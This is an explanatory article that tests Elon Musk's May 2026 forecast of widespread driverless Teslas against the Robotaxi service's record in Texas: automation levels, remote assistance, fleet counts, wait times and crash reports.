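# Elon Musk's May 2026 promise in Tel Aviv of driverless Teslas across the United States

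## What is a driverless Tesla taxi, and how did the service begin?

Tesla Robotaxi is a ride-hailing service that the American carmaker Tesla opened in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. Passengers order a car in an app, as with Uber, and Tesla's software drives it. For the first seven months, a Tesla employee rode on every trip, ready to step in. On 18 May 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a transport conference in Tel Aviv that Teslas with nobody inside already ran in three Texas cities and would "probably" be widespread in the United States by the end of the year. People use "self-driving Tesla" to mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others, so judging that promise requires defining some terms.

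### Who is the driver?

Engineers and regulators sort automated cars into six levels, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, summarizes in a chart, *Levels of Automation*. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives and watches the road. The car may give warnings or brake in an emergency (Level 0), help continuously with either steering or speed (Level 1), or help with both at once (Level 2). At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible for driving within limited service areas and needs no human driver. At Level 5, it can do the same without those limits.

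Level 2 and Level 4 differ in who is responsible for the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the standard behind the levels, defines them by expected roles rather than performance. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it. By the same reasoning, a Level 2 car that goes a thousand miles without a correction is still a Level 2 car, because someone was supposed to be watching the whole time. A company that wants to remove that person has to show that the car can also handle rare dangerous situations, and a smooth test ride is very weak evidence of that.

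With this in hand, one can pull apart three things that Musk's statements often run together.

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the software Tesla's customers use in their own cars. It steers, changes lanes and makes turns on nearly any road, but it is a Level 2 system, as Fortune (2025) noted a month before the Austin launch. Tesla says on its support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that the features do not make the car autonomous and that the owner remains responsible for its speed and control at all times.

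Tesla owns and runs the cars in its Robotaxi fleet. It classes the cars' driving system as Level 4 in its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, a guide for police and fire crews dated 27 April 2026. When one of these cars runs "unsupervised", nobody on board has the job of watching or intervening.

In May 2026, Tesla did not yet offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars, which would let owners sleep on the way to work or send the car out to earn fares. Asked in April when it would come, Musk said he was "just guessing" but "probably in the fourth quarter", according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026). By October, Tesla had moved the target to the second quarter of 2027 and limited the feature to owners who add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet and to that fleet's mapped zones, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD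 to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, gives the same date and says the Model Y will be the first model to qualify. In late November, the first American customers received version 15 of FSD, which Musk said also ran in the robotaxis. Schock (2026) noted in *FSD 15 ist da* that the customers' cars still needed a driver.

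The confusion comes partly from the hardware. Just before the Austin launch, Musk described the robotaxis as "unmodified Tesla cars coming straight from the factory". Fortune (2025) took this as support for his earlier decision to put self-driving computers in every Tesla. However, Tesla had previously spoken of slightly modified Model Ys, and in April 2026 Musk conceded that cars with the company's third-generation computer, which it began fitting in 2019, could not drive unsupervised. Even with identical hardware, the same car can be Level 2 when privately owned and Level 4 in Tesla's fleet, because in the fleet Tesla takes over the driver's role, in places it chooses and with staff on call.

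Those places make up the service area, or geofence, which is the mapped zone where the cars may carry passengers. Tesla says it designed the system for much broader conditions, which would not confine a car to one part of one city. Its first responder plan lists all public roads, from freeways to rural roads, by day and night and in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. The plan excludes flooding, heavy rain, icy roads and hurricane-strength winds.

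### The people who can step in

A safety monitor is a Tesla employee who rides in the car and can stop it or take over. Monitors sat in either the driver's seat or the front passenger seat, with a "kill switch" within reach, according to a Verge article that TechYes republished as *Elon musk tesla fsd unsupervised missed goals* (2026).

When a car has no human monitor on board, the people who can help it work from an office, and their work is usually called remote assistance. Interiano (2026) gives the industry's definition in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, written for the driverless-truck company Aurora. Under this definition, remote staff supply information or advice, and the software on board decides whether and how to act on it. Aurora was answering questions that Senator Edward Markey had sent to seven companies.

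Tesla allows its staff to do more than advise the car. The company told Markey in a letter of 26 March 2026 that employees in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, work through a queue of help requests from the software or from riders. They may advise the car, change its path or destination, move it a short way forward or back, unlock its doors and restart its systems. If all of that fails, they may drive it remotely, which is called teleoperation. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says the purpose is to get a car out of an awkward spot without waiting for someone to reach it.

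If the letter is accurate, those limits mean that people in an office are not quietly driving the taxis around town. They don't show how often the software gets stuck. Tesla and the six other companies declined to give a figure, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on their replies. The figure matters because cars that need help on every trip would require far more staff as the fleet grows than cars that need it once in a thousand trips, even though a passenger could hardly tell the difference.

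Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the largest in the United States by paid rides, differs in that its remote staff never drive the cars, according to its letter of 17 February 2026. They can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never done so outside training. About 70 of them were on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. But even advice from remote staff can lead to errors. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

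### A ride from request to drop-off

Tesla sets out the course of a ride in two pages for passengers, *Robotaxi* and *Get Support With Robotaxi*, and in the first responder plan. This is how the company designed it to go in a Model Y with no monitor on board:

1. The passenger opens the app, enters a destination inside the service area, checks the fare and the expected wait, and confirms. Tesla accepts no new rides when it expects extreme weather.
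2. The car drives to the pickup point empty. Remote staff can help if the software requests it. The car parks, flashes its hazard lights and waits for seven minutes, after which Tesla may cancel the ride.
3. The passenger compares the license plate with the one in the app, gets in, fastens the seat belt and taps "Start Ride". (On the first Austin rides there was one more step, as Engadget described in *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*: the safety monitor verified the passenger's identity.)
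4. On the way the passenger can tap "Support" to talk to an employee, or "Pull Over" to make the car stop at the nearest safe place. Taking the wheel is not on offer. Even a police officer who needs to move the car by hand must first show identification to one of its cameras, so that Tesla's staff can release the controls. Police can stop the car in the ordinary way, by following it with lights and siren on. If the car loses its connection or some of its hardware fails, it tries to pull over without help.
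5. After a collision the car stops in its lane, turns on its hazard lights and opens an audio line to Tesla. If nobody inside answers, staff call 911. The software cannot resume driving until an employee has reviewed the incident.
6. At the destination the car parks, the passenger gets out and closes the doors, and the car leaves for its next ride, a parking lot or a charger.

All the human interventions on this list are slow, so they suit a car that is stuck, lost or already damaged. Waymo says in its letter that requests to its remote staff are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time. A safety monitor is the only person who might react fast enough to prevent a crash, and without one the car relies entirely on its software. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from a fleet with monitors about how it would do without them.

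### Cameras, lidar and maps

Tesla relies on cameras to guide its cars, and the robotaxis have eight. According to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of the owner's manual, the car's computer builds a model of the surroundings from images taken on all sides, and neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules) process the images to guide the car. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in 2021, and it has never relied on lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses. Musk has called lidar "stupid, expensive and unnecessary". He says the hardware for full autonomy already exists and the remaining problem is software, which Tesla trains on the driving of millions of customers. He also used to object to detailed maps, arguing that a car that depends on them is brittle.

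Waymo combines cameras with lidar, radar and three-dimensional maps accurate to centimeters. It says it does this for redundancy, and its letter describes a system with redundant computers, sensors and software. Lidar measures distances that a camera system has to infer from images, and radar keeps working in fog or glare, so one sensor can compensate for another. This approach requires more equipment on every car and a detailed survey of every city before the service opens there.

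Tesla's approach makes a promise like Musk's conceivable, because a mass-produced car that needed no special sensors and no survey could, in principle, start driving itself nearly everywhere at about the same time. So far, though, Tesla has opened its driverless service zone by zone, as Waymo does. Tesla has also changed its position on maps. In October 2026 the company said it was building its own maps to fix FSD's trouble with speed limits and parking, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD*. These maps need not resemble Waymo's three-dimensional surveys, but they make the difference between the two companies less clear than it was.

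### From Austin to Houston, June 2025 to April 2026

Tesla gave the first rides on 22 June 2025 to invited passengers in Austin, many of them promoters of its products or its stock. Every car carried a human monitor. Some riders posted videos of uneventful trips, but others filmed cars that entered the wrong lane, braked for no visible reason or let passengers out in an intersection. The next day, NHTSA contacted Tesla about the incidents.

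On 30 July 2025 Tesla added the San Francisco Bay Area, with a safety driver behind the wheel of each car. In effect, passengers there hired a car whose driver used FSD, so the Bay Area provides very little evidence about driverless operation, even though it greatly expanded the service area.

In January 2026 Tesla took the monitors out of a few of the Austin cars. This is the real start of the driverless service, whatever name the company uses for the months before it. (In its March letter to Markey Tesla dated its "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin to June 2025, when every car still had an employee in it.)

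Tesla extended the service to Dallas and Houston on 18 April 2026. With Austin, these were the three Texas cities Musk would mention in Tel Aviv a month later. The service in the two new cities ran without monitors from the first day, but it started very small. The Houston zone covered about 24 square miles of suburbs, nearly 14 miles northwest of downtown, and had two cars, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch*, which drew on counts by the website Robotaxi Tracker. The Dallas zone was about the same size and included all of downtown. The Austin zone had grown to 244 square miles by then, though most of its cars still carried a safety driver. Joann Muller, who covers transportation for Axios, called the rollout "pretty conservative" for a company that has bet its future on autonomy, and attributed the two-car start in Houston to software that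 Tesla still had to perfect.

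## What did Musk say in Tel Aviv, and did he admit to problems?

On 18 May, a month after Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston, Musk spoke by live video to the Samson International Smart Mobility Summit in Tel Aviv, which Israel's transport ministry hosts. The war with Iran had delayed the conference from March, according to Jewish Insider's *Elon Musk lauds Israeli innovation as ‘No. 1 in the world’* (2026). Musk had been due to attend in person as guest of honor. He blamed his absence on preparations for the stock market listing of SpaceX, his rocket company, while Transportation Minister Miri Regev blamed the security situation, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported. He spoke from Austin, where it was about 2:30 a.m. Daniella Gera-Margaliot, a deputy director general at the ministry, interviewed him, according to CTech's *Elon Musk* (2026).

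### The remarks on self-driving

Musk said Tesla already had "some vehicles operating with no people inside and no safety monitors" in three Texas cities, and that the service would "probably be widespread in the US by the end of this year". The quotes are from Electrek's *Musk says Tesla unsupervised FSD will be ‘widespread’ in the US*, and Ynetnews's paraphrase of his remarks closely matches them.

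Other outlets made the forecast weaker or stronger. Reuters' *Tesla's Musk expects widespread use in US of cars without human monitors* describes the cars as becoming "more widespread" in its opening line and expanding "nationwide" in the next paragraph. GMX's *Elon Musk thinks self-driving cars will become widespread in the US* (2026) then put Reuters' paraphrase in quotation marks, as if Musk had said it. Adding one city would make the cars "more widespread", while "nationwide" suggests service from coast to coast. Electrek and Ynetnews both report "probably" and "widespread", so that is the wording to judge his forecast by.

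Musk's description of the present was accurate. Electrek, which was scathing about his forecast, put the driverless fleet at about 30 cars across the three cities, which "some vehicles" fairly describes.

Musk also hoped to bring self-driving technology to Israel, but it is less clear which kind he meant. CTech reports that he hoped the cars with nobody inside would reach Israel too. Ynetnews quotes him as unsure whether Tesla had approval there: "I think we may have. We'll get it soon hopefully". The remark about approval probably concerned FSD (Supervised), the software that needs a driver. Globes' *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Regev named FSD when she told the summit that her ministry was promoting autonomous driving.

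Musk repeated his argument that because humans drive with eyes and a "biological neural net", a car should manage with cameras and a digital one. At the same summit Anna Michlin, a vice president at the Israeli lidar maker Innoviz, argued for combining cameras, radar and lidar, as Waymo does. She told the news agency The Media Line, whose report The Jerusalem Post carried, that cameras depend on light while lidar supplies its own. Neither is a neutral judge, since Michlin sells lidar and Musk sells cars without it. The human example shows only that vision with a good enough brain behind it can be enough to drive as well as people do. Musk expects the system to become "at least an order of magnitude safer" than human drivers, meaning at least ten times safer. A computer could gain some of that margin by never being tired, drunk or distracted, but the human example can't show that it would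 gain all of it.

Electrek accused Musk of contradicting himself here, saying he had claimed on X six weeks earlier that FSD was already "10X safer". But in that post, which Teslarati reproduced, the tenfold figure was a future goal, as it was in Tel Aviv. Musk wrote that self-driving Teslas save many lives and that "the statistics are unequivocal", but that even "when we improve safety 10X", Tesla would still face lawsuits over the people who died. His Tel Aviv remarks conflict more mildly with Tesla's April earnings call, where he said the current software was already "significantly safer than a human". In Tel Aviv he spoke of a clear path to that point.

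His longest-range forecast was that AI would drive "probably 90% of all distance driven" in ten years, and perhaps in five. Globes and NDTV's *Israel Is Number One In World In Innovation* (2026) instead give "90% of all vehicles", in nearly identical English, which suggests that both worked from the same summary or translation. The difference matters because a taxi that runs all day covers many times the distance of a private car, so self-driving cars could account for 90% of the distance while making up far less than 90% of the vehicles. Electrek's writer agreed that most driving would be autonomous within five to ten years, but dismissed the forecast for December 2026 as "fan fiction". These views are compatible, since the long-range forecast provides very little support for the short-range one.

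### Was there an admission?

None of these accounts reports Musk admitting that the Robotaxi service had problems, though readers could easily think he did. Reuters reporters had tried the taxis and met long waits, missing cars and distant drop-off points, and Reuters included their findings in the third paragraph of its story about his speech. The Independent's *Elon Musk believes self-driving will become a ‘niche activity’ within 10 years* (2026) reduced the story to a few bullet points, with the complaints directly between two of Musk's forecasts. It attributes the complaints to the Reuters reporters, but a hurried reader could miss that.

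When Musk talked about danger, he meant robots, not taxi service in Houston. "We always want to be a little paranoid", he said, adding that a "Terminator" scenario was unlikely but "not impossible". NDTV's *Elon Musk Predicts 90% Of Travel Will Be Autonomous In 10 Years* (2026) describes these remarks as acknowledging the risks of advanced AI and robotics.

The interviewer may have asked Musk directly about the obstacles. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Drops Massive Hint About Upcoming SpaceX IPO at Mobility Summit* (2026), which quotes a transcript by the account What's Up Tesla, reports that the interviewer asked about the main hurdles to spreading autonomous technology around the world, and that Musk answered with the case for cameras. The Jerusalem Post reports much the same answer but says the question was about Tesla's approach. Musk sidestepped the obstacles if Tesla North's version is right,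 but in The Jerusalem Post's version this question didn't raise them.

All of these reports are selective, so Musk could have made a remark that none of them include. The full recording would settle the matter. Sawyer Merritt, who posts Tesla news on X, shared it there the same day, according to Basenor's *Elon Musk on Tesla Robotaxi* (2026). But if Musk had admitted that his taxis were hard to get, it would have been one of the most newsworthy lines of the interview. Electrek was looking for inconsistencies in his remarks and is unlikely to have left it out.

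### What he conceded in April

Musk had been much more forthcoming four weeks earlier, on Tesla's 22 April earnings call. *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (Alvarez, 2026) contains the questions and answers.

An analyst from Wells Fargo asked which safety measures had given Tesla the confidence to expand. After one of his executives answered, Musk volunteered that much of what limited wider deployment was "not safety issues but convenience issues". He said Tesla programs the cars for maximum safety, so a car sometimes "gets paranoid and gets stuck". Some cars got stuck at railroad crossings, and others at a light that never changed from red. In Austin, a dozen or more robotaxis waited in line in a left-turn lane behind a bus that had been hit by a Waymo car and was not going to move. Cars blocked by construction kept driving around the block and trying the same turn again, in what Musk called "literal infinite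 loops".

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president for AI software, had already mentioned cars that block intersections or drop people off at "slightly incorrect locations". The second problem overlaps with a complaint from the Reuters test rides about distant drop-off points. Neither he nor Musk mentioned long waits or a shortage of cars.

Musk did admit to problems with the service, on an earnings call in April. The word "convenience" understates them. A row of stopped taxis obstructs everyone else on the road, as Musk partly conceded when he said it "drives people crazy". Stuck cars also create work for Tesla's remote staff, and the company has declined to tell Senator Markey how often its cars need help. Musk's anecdotes show what kinds of trouble the cars get into, but not how often.

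He also gave two different accounts of what was holding the service back. In his opening remarks, he said the limiting factor was "rigorous validation", because Tesla didn't want a single accident or injury as it expanded. By the end of the call, he said "the single biggest thing" was cars getting stuck. Musk didn't explain how the two accounts fit together, but they could both be true if, for example, safety checks delay the opening of new cities while stuck cars keep fleets small in existing ones.

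Asked about plans beyond Austin, he hoped to have "unsupervised FSD or Robotaxi" running in "a dozen or so states by the end of this year". He called this a "very cautious approach" and said the driverless expansion had injured nobody so far. He didn't expect the revenue to be "super material" in 2026. (In a company of Tesla's size even a fairly large taxi business might not be, so this is only a weak hint that he expected few cars.)

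Musk made the remarks about difficult roads while answering a separate question about when customers' own cars would drive unsupervised. He guessed the fourth quarter, then said it would be hard to release the feature "to everyone, everywhere, all at once". Some places have complex or unsafe intersections, bad road markings or difficult weather, so Tesla would release it gradually, as it confirmed each area to be safe. Electrek later quoted him as saying the fourth quarter "at the earliest", but those words aren't in his answer. He was guessing at a likely date and didn't rule out an earlier one.

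### Do the two statements conflict?

Musk's fourth-quarter guess and his Tel Aviv forecast were mostly about different products, though Electrek compared them and called the "whiplash" remarkable. The fourth-quarter guess was for cars that customers own. In Tel Aviv, Musk was talking about vehicles already driving empty in three Texas cities, and only Tesla's own fleet fits that description. Musk caused some of the confusion himself, since he tends to say "unsupervised FSD or Robotaxi" as if they were one thing.

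The April statement about a dozen or so states does match the Tel Aviv promise. It covers the same service and has the same deadline, and "widespread" could be a vaguer term for that many states.

Another answer Musk gave on the April call is harder to reconcile with what he said in Tel Aviv. A shareholder had asked whether software version 14.3 was still the last piece of the puzzle for large-scale driverless service, or whether everyone had to wait for version 15. Musk said 14.3 was the last piece for unsupervised driving itself. But he said Tesla knew of major improvements to the software's architecture that would make it safer, and he didn't think it right to go to "very large-scale" service before finishing, validating and releasing them. Earlier in the call he had described version 15 as a complete overhaul of the architecture and said he expected it "hopefully by the end of this year,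 but certainly by early next year".

These answers leave almost no room for large-scale service in 2026. Even if version 15 arrived on the hopeful date, Tesla would have had to put many thousands of cars on the road within days. The first American customers got it in late November, which left only about five weeks. Until version 15 arrived, Elluswamy said, Tesla would keep expanding on version 14.3. The plan in April was therefore for a service that reached many places but stayed small in each of them. Musk acknowledged the ambiguity, saying that it "depends on what your definition of large scale is". If "widespread" meant a few cars in each of many states, his May forecast matched what he said in April. But if it meant that large numbers of Americans would be riding in driverless Teslas, he was forecasting something that he had said in April Tesla should not yet do.

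### What would count as "widespread"?

Musk attached no number to the word in any of the published accounts. Here are five ways to measure it, roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

- Any driverless service outside Texas. One car in Phoenix would do. Tesla has had a permit for ride-hailing in Arizona since November 2025, according to Reuters, but a permit isn't a service, and the Bay Area cars don't count while they have a driver at the wheel. This fits "more widespread" but is a very low bar for "widespread".
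- Service in many states. Here Musk supplied the number himself: a dozen or so.
- Service for a large share of the population. Musk used this yardstick in July 2025, when he said that "We'll probably have autonomous ride-hailing in about half the population" by the end of that year, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). Half the population is about 170 million people. The way of counting matters a lot here. The twelve largest states hold nearly 60% of Americans, so Tesla could claim to be in states with most of the population while its service areas covered a few suburbs. The stricter count includes only people who live inside a service area.
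- Rides that people can actually get. The test would be how long passengers wait and how often the app finds no car, measured over many attempts at different times of day.
- Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars. Tesla had nearly 1.3 million paying FSD customers worldwide in April, so this is the only route by which the number of driverless Teslas could jump almost overnight. (Cars with the third-generation computer would first need a new computer and new cameras.) Tesla has since put the feature off until 2027, as Lambert reported, so by this measure the forecast has already failed.

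The dozen states are probably the fairest test, because Musk named them only four weeks before Tel Aviv, for the same service and deadline. But that test alone is too easy to pass. Tesla opened in Houston with two cars. Two cars in each of twelve states would make 24, fewer than Tesla was already running in Texas in May, and nobody would call that widespread. It seems reasonable to also require that people inside the service areas can usually get a ride when they ask for one.

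### What "probably" commits him to

By saying "probably", Musk claimed only better-than-even odds. That was weaker than a promise and weaker than his statement in January, when he told the World Economic Forum that he expected robotaxis to be "very widespread" in the United States by year-end, according to Technology Magazine's *Davos*.

A forecast like this can be reasonable and still fail. If the true odds were 60%, it would fail four times in ten, so a miss in December would by itself be weak evidence about Musk's judgment. A series of misses would be stronger evidence, because someone who says "probably" to mean 60% should miss four independent forecasts in a row only about one time in 40. The chance is higher for Musk because his forecasts aren't independent, and one software delay can make him miss several dates. But after enough misses, a listener should stop taking "probably" to mean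 "more likely than not".

By December 2026 Musk was making a much bolder forecast. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that he was "99% confident" unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. At that level of confidence, a single miss would count heavily against him. But "work" is also a vague word, because Tesla could say that its software "works" in a country whose government has never let it drive without a human.

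## How well did the service work in May 2026?

When Musk addressed the Tel Aviv summit by video link, Tesla had roughly 20 to 40 cars in Texas that carried passengers with no employee on board. People who opened the app often faced a long wait or found no car, and some riders were dropped off a 15-minute walk from their destination. The crashes Tesla had reported by then were nearly all minor, but every one involved a car with a safety monitor, so they are poor evidence about the safety of the driverless cars Musk was describing.

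### Counting the cars

Published counts of Tesla's fleet in these weeks look contradictory, mostly because they cover different sets of cars:

| Date in 2026 | Cars | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | about 50 | Teslas in service in Austin, with or without a monitor |
| 13 May | 39 | Driverless Teslas that volunteers had ever spotted in Texas |
| 26 May | 20 | Driverless Teslas that volunteers had spotted in Texas in the past week |
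| 28 May | 42 | Teslas on the state's register for driverless use |
| 9 June | 59 | Teslas on the same register |

The volunteers who spot a robotaxi send its license plate and a photo to Robotaxi Tracker, and administrators check both before adding the car, according to the site's *Methodology*. The site misses any car that nobody has photographed, so it may undercount.

Its cumulative figure includes every car ever seen running without a monitor. That figure was 25 in late April (Electrek), 32 on 3 May (Dallas Express, *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Gains Ground In Dallas As Texas Driverless Race Grows*, 2026) and 39 on 13 May (CleanTechnica, *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing*, 2026). On the day of the speech, Electrek reported about 30 cars, including five in Dallas and six in Houston. Those city figures match the cumulative count, so Electrek was probably using a slightly old version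 of it.

The site's active figure includes only cars that someone has seen in the past seven days, and journalists have confused it with the cumulative count. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows* compared 25 cumulative cars in April with 20 active ones in late May. The same article puts April's active figure at about 17, so by that measure the driverless fleet had grown slightly. It also mentions a chart with a peak around the start of April, so there may have been some real decline since then. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) appears to make the same mistake, comparing the 20 with mid-May's 39. By mid-June the active figure had fallen to 14, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*. With numbers this small, a few volunteers staying home could account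 for much of the change.

Austin officials got their figure of about 50 from a different source. The city asks the companies, which have no legal duty to answer, according to the Austin Monitor's report on a July 2025 briefing. At that time, a City of Austin slide listed about 20 Teslas. The May 2026 figure is close to the tracker's count. CleanTechnica found 48 Teslas listed as carrying riders in Austin, 27 of them driverless, so more than 40% still had a safety monitor.

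The state's count of 42 Teslas became public on 28 May, when Texas began to require authorization for commercial driverless vehicles. It was the first official count of Tesla's fleet in the state, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). A company can register a car and leave it parked, as EVXL points out, and the state doesn't say which city a car works in. Still, 42 is too few to include every Tesla that carried passengers in Texas and is close to the tracker's 39, so Tesla had probably registered only the cars it ran without monitors.

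That would also explain the jump to 59 twelve days later. In early June Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy announced that driverless cars could now pick up passengers anywhere in the Austin zone instead of only part of it, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). Tesla may have registered cars that had been driving around Austin with monitors. The tracker's mid-May list of Teslas carrying riders in Texas, with or without monitors, adds up to 59 (48 in Austin, five in Dallas and six in Houston), though that could be a coincidence.

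Waymo had 577 cars on the register on 28 May, nearly 14 times as many as Tesla. Avride had 317 and Amazon's Zoox had 35, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). In Austin, the city's figures put Waymo ahead of Tesla by about five to one, but this understates Waymo's lead because Tesla's 50 cars included those with monitors.

### Trying to get a ride

The best evidence on waiting times comes from Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times*, published six days before the speech. A reporter in Austin checked the app eight times a day, from morning through evening, for three weeks in April, for a total of up to 168 checks. The wait was over 15 minutes about half the time and at least 25 minutes in more than a quarter of checks. No car was available 27% of the time.

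Reuters doesn't specify whether "half" means half of all checks or half of those that found a car. If it means all checks, a rider had about a 23% chance of being offered a car within 15 minutes. If it means only the checks that found a car, the chance was about 37%. Either way, most people in a hurry would have had to find another ride. Most of Tesla's Austin cars still had monitors in April, so the shortage affected the whole service and not only its driverless part. (Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi’s ‘convenience issues’ are hiding the real safety bottleneck* puts availability below 20%, but it doesn't explain what that figure measures, and Reuters' 27% without a car implies 73%.)

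On a Monday at 4:55 p.m., a reporter testing Tesla's service in Dallas tried to get from Southern Methodist University to City Hall, about 5 miles away. Uber offered a car in 8 minutes for a 22-minute ride. Tesla's app offered nothing for 36 minutes, then a car that was 19 minutes away. The car stayed off the expressway that leads downtown and spent nearly 35 minutes on surface streets. It let the reporter out at a parking lot a 15-minute walk from City Hall.

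The trip took about 105 minutes in total, compared with 30 by Uber. Of the 75 extra minutes, 47 came from the wait and 28 from the slow route and the walk. A bigger fleet would therefore have removed most of the delay, but even with a car waiting at the curb the trip would have taken 50 minutes.

When the reporter pressed the support button, an agent said the area around City Hall was "restricted", although Tesla's published map showed it and the rest of downtown Dallas inside the service area. "We're still in the beta version", the agent said. On two more trips to downtown destinations, the app again planned a drop-off about 15 minutes' walk away. On one of them, to a farmers' market, the car stopped on the other side of a freeway, and the reporter had to walk under overpasses that were full of trash and smelled of urine.

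On another Dallas ride, the car missed the same left turn four times, each time going straight on and circling the block. The turn was opposite a freeway off-ramp with "do not enter" signs. The reporter described the problem to a remote attendant, and the car made the turn soon afterwards. Reuters doesn't say whether the attendant intervened. The episode closely resembles the "infinite loops" Musk had described to investors in April.

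In Houston, a reporter got one ride on a weeknight. When she tried to book another, the app offered her the same car, 13 minutes away, and later canceled the ride. She searched for 30 more minutes, found nothing and took an Uber.

A few rides in each city can reveal kinds of failure but not how common they are, and the services in Dallas and Houston were new. *Launch of Tesla Robotaxi Services* (Rastogi, 2026), a memo to the Dallas city council, dates the launch there to 19 April, so the service was at most about three weeks old when Reuters tried it. The Austin service wasn't new, but Insurance Journal reports that a Bloomberg reporter who tried it in the weeks before 10 June also met waits of up to 30 minutes and periods when the app refused bookings. Three of the reporter's ten rides had a monitor. One driverless car arrived, displayed an error message and wouldn't start the ride, and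 the remote assistant advised the reporter to order another car, which was 13 minutes away. Another car let the reporter out in an alley, where it temporarily blocked a truck.

### The crash record

As of 12 May, Tesla had reported 15 crashes in Austin to NHTSA, according to Reuters. Most involved no injuries, and one sent someone to the hospital. Outsiders could learn little else because Tesla had asked the agency to redact every description as confidential business information. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that no other operator of automated cars did this. Tesla argued that publishing the descriptions would cause it "financial harm".

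Tesla then changed its mind, and by 16 May, two days before Musk's speech, the descriptions of 17 crashes (the 15 plus two from March) were public. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces them and labels each by who or what caused the contact. In eight of the 17, somebody else ran into the Tesla, and in six of those eight the Tesla was standing still. In one, it was stopped at a red light when the bicycle rack of a turning city bus scraped its side.

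In seven others, the Tesla hit something while the software was driving. It reversed into an electrical pole at 1 mph, drove into a metal chain across a parking lot entrance at 6 mph, and clipped a parked tow truck at 4 mph and a trailer hitch at 18 mph. It hit curbs twice, once after a puncture. The fastest collision, at 27 mph, was with a dog that had run into the road and ran off afterwards. None of these collisions is alarming, but a car without a monitor will have to handle chains, hitches and poles on its own.

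Two people suffered minor injuries. One was a safety monitor who sought medical evaluation after an SUV hit the back of a car creeping forward at 2 mph. (CleanTechnica found a far worse tally on the tracker, with 30 incidents and five major injuries. That doesn't match the reports, and the tracker may have counted several versions of the same report.)

The other injury happened in one of two crashes in which a teleoperator was driving. In July 2025 a Tesla had stopped at the side of a street and wouldn't go on, so the safety monitor asked for help. The teleoperator turned left across the street, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation. The teleoperator drove straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph, scraping a fender and a tire. Neither car had passengers.

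A third such crash happened in Houston in May but didn't become public until July. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that a Model Y had stopped on a dead-end road, and a remote operator was getting it out when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt.

All three speeds are below the 10 mph limit that Tesla had described to Senator Markey. The limit keeps the damage small, but the remote driver can still fail to see a fence. Crash reports contain only crashes, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision is misleading. It would be true even if Tesla's remote staff had freed a thousand other cars without damage. Nobody outside Tesla can work out the actual collision rate, because the company won't disclose how often its staff take over.

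Tesla had reported 22 crashes by July, including that one. In Dallas in May, a car turned into a parking lot entrance at 5 mph and hit a metal chain, just as a car in Austin had done eight months earlier. Since Tesla ran its Dallas and Houston cars without monitors, the crashes into the chain and the tree stump were probably among the first with no employee on board. In two more crashes, both in Austin, another vehicle reversed into the Tesla. In one of these, which involved an SUV in a parking lot, Tesla wrote that its car had come to a stop but listed it as "Backing" in another field of the same report.

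Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes known in February and got one crash every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figures, the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis' crash rate looks four times as high. But Tesla's list includes scraped curbs and clipped mirrors, which human drivers seldom report, and the monitors presumably prevented some crashes. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so the factor of four is weak evidence. Tesla's low total is also weak evidence of safety. In mid-June, Tesla had 18 reported incidents and Waymo had roughly 697, but Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week with about 3,000 cars.

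Lieutenant William White, who oversees autonomous-vehicle safety for the Austin police, gave Reuters a fairly favorable account. He said Tesla had had no major crashes and no traffic citations in the city, and had generally been responsive to its questions. (In June the investor Cathie Wood, a longtime Musk supporter, posted that Tesla had received a $75 ticket during her ride.)

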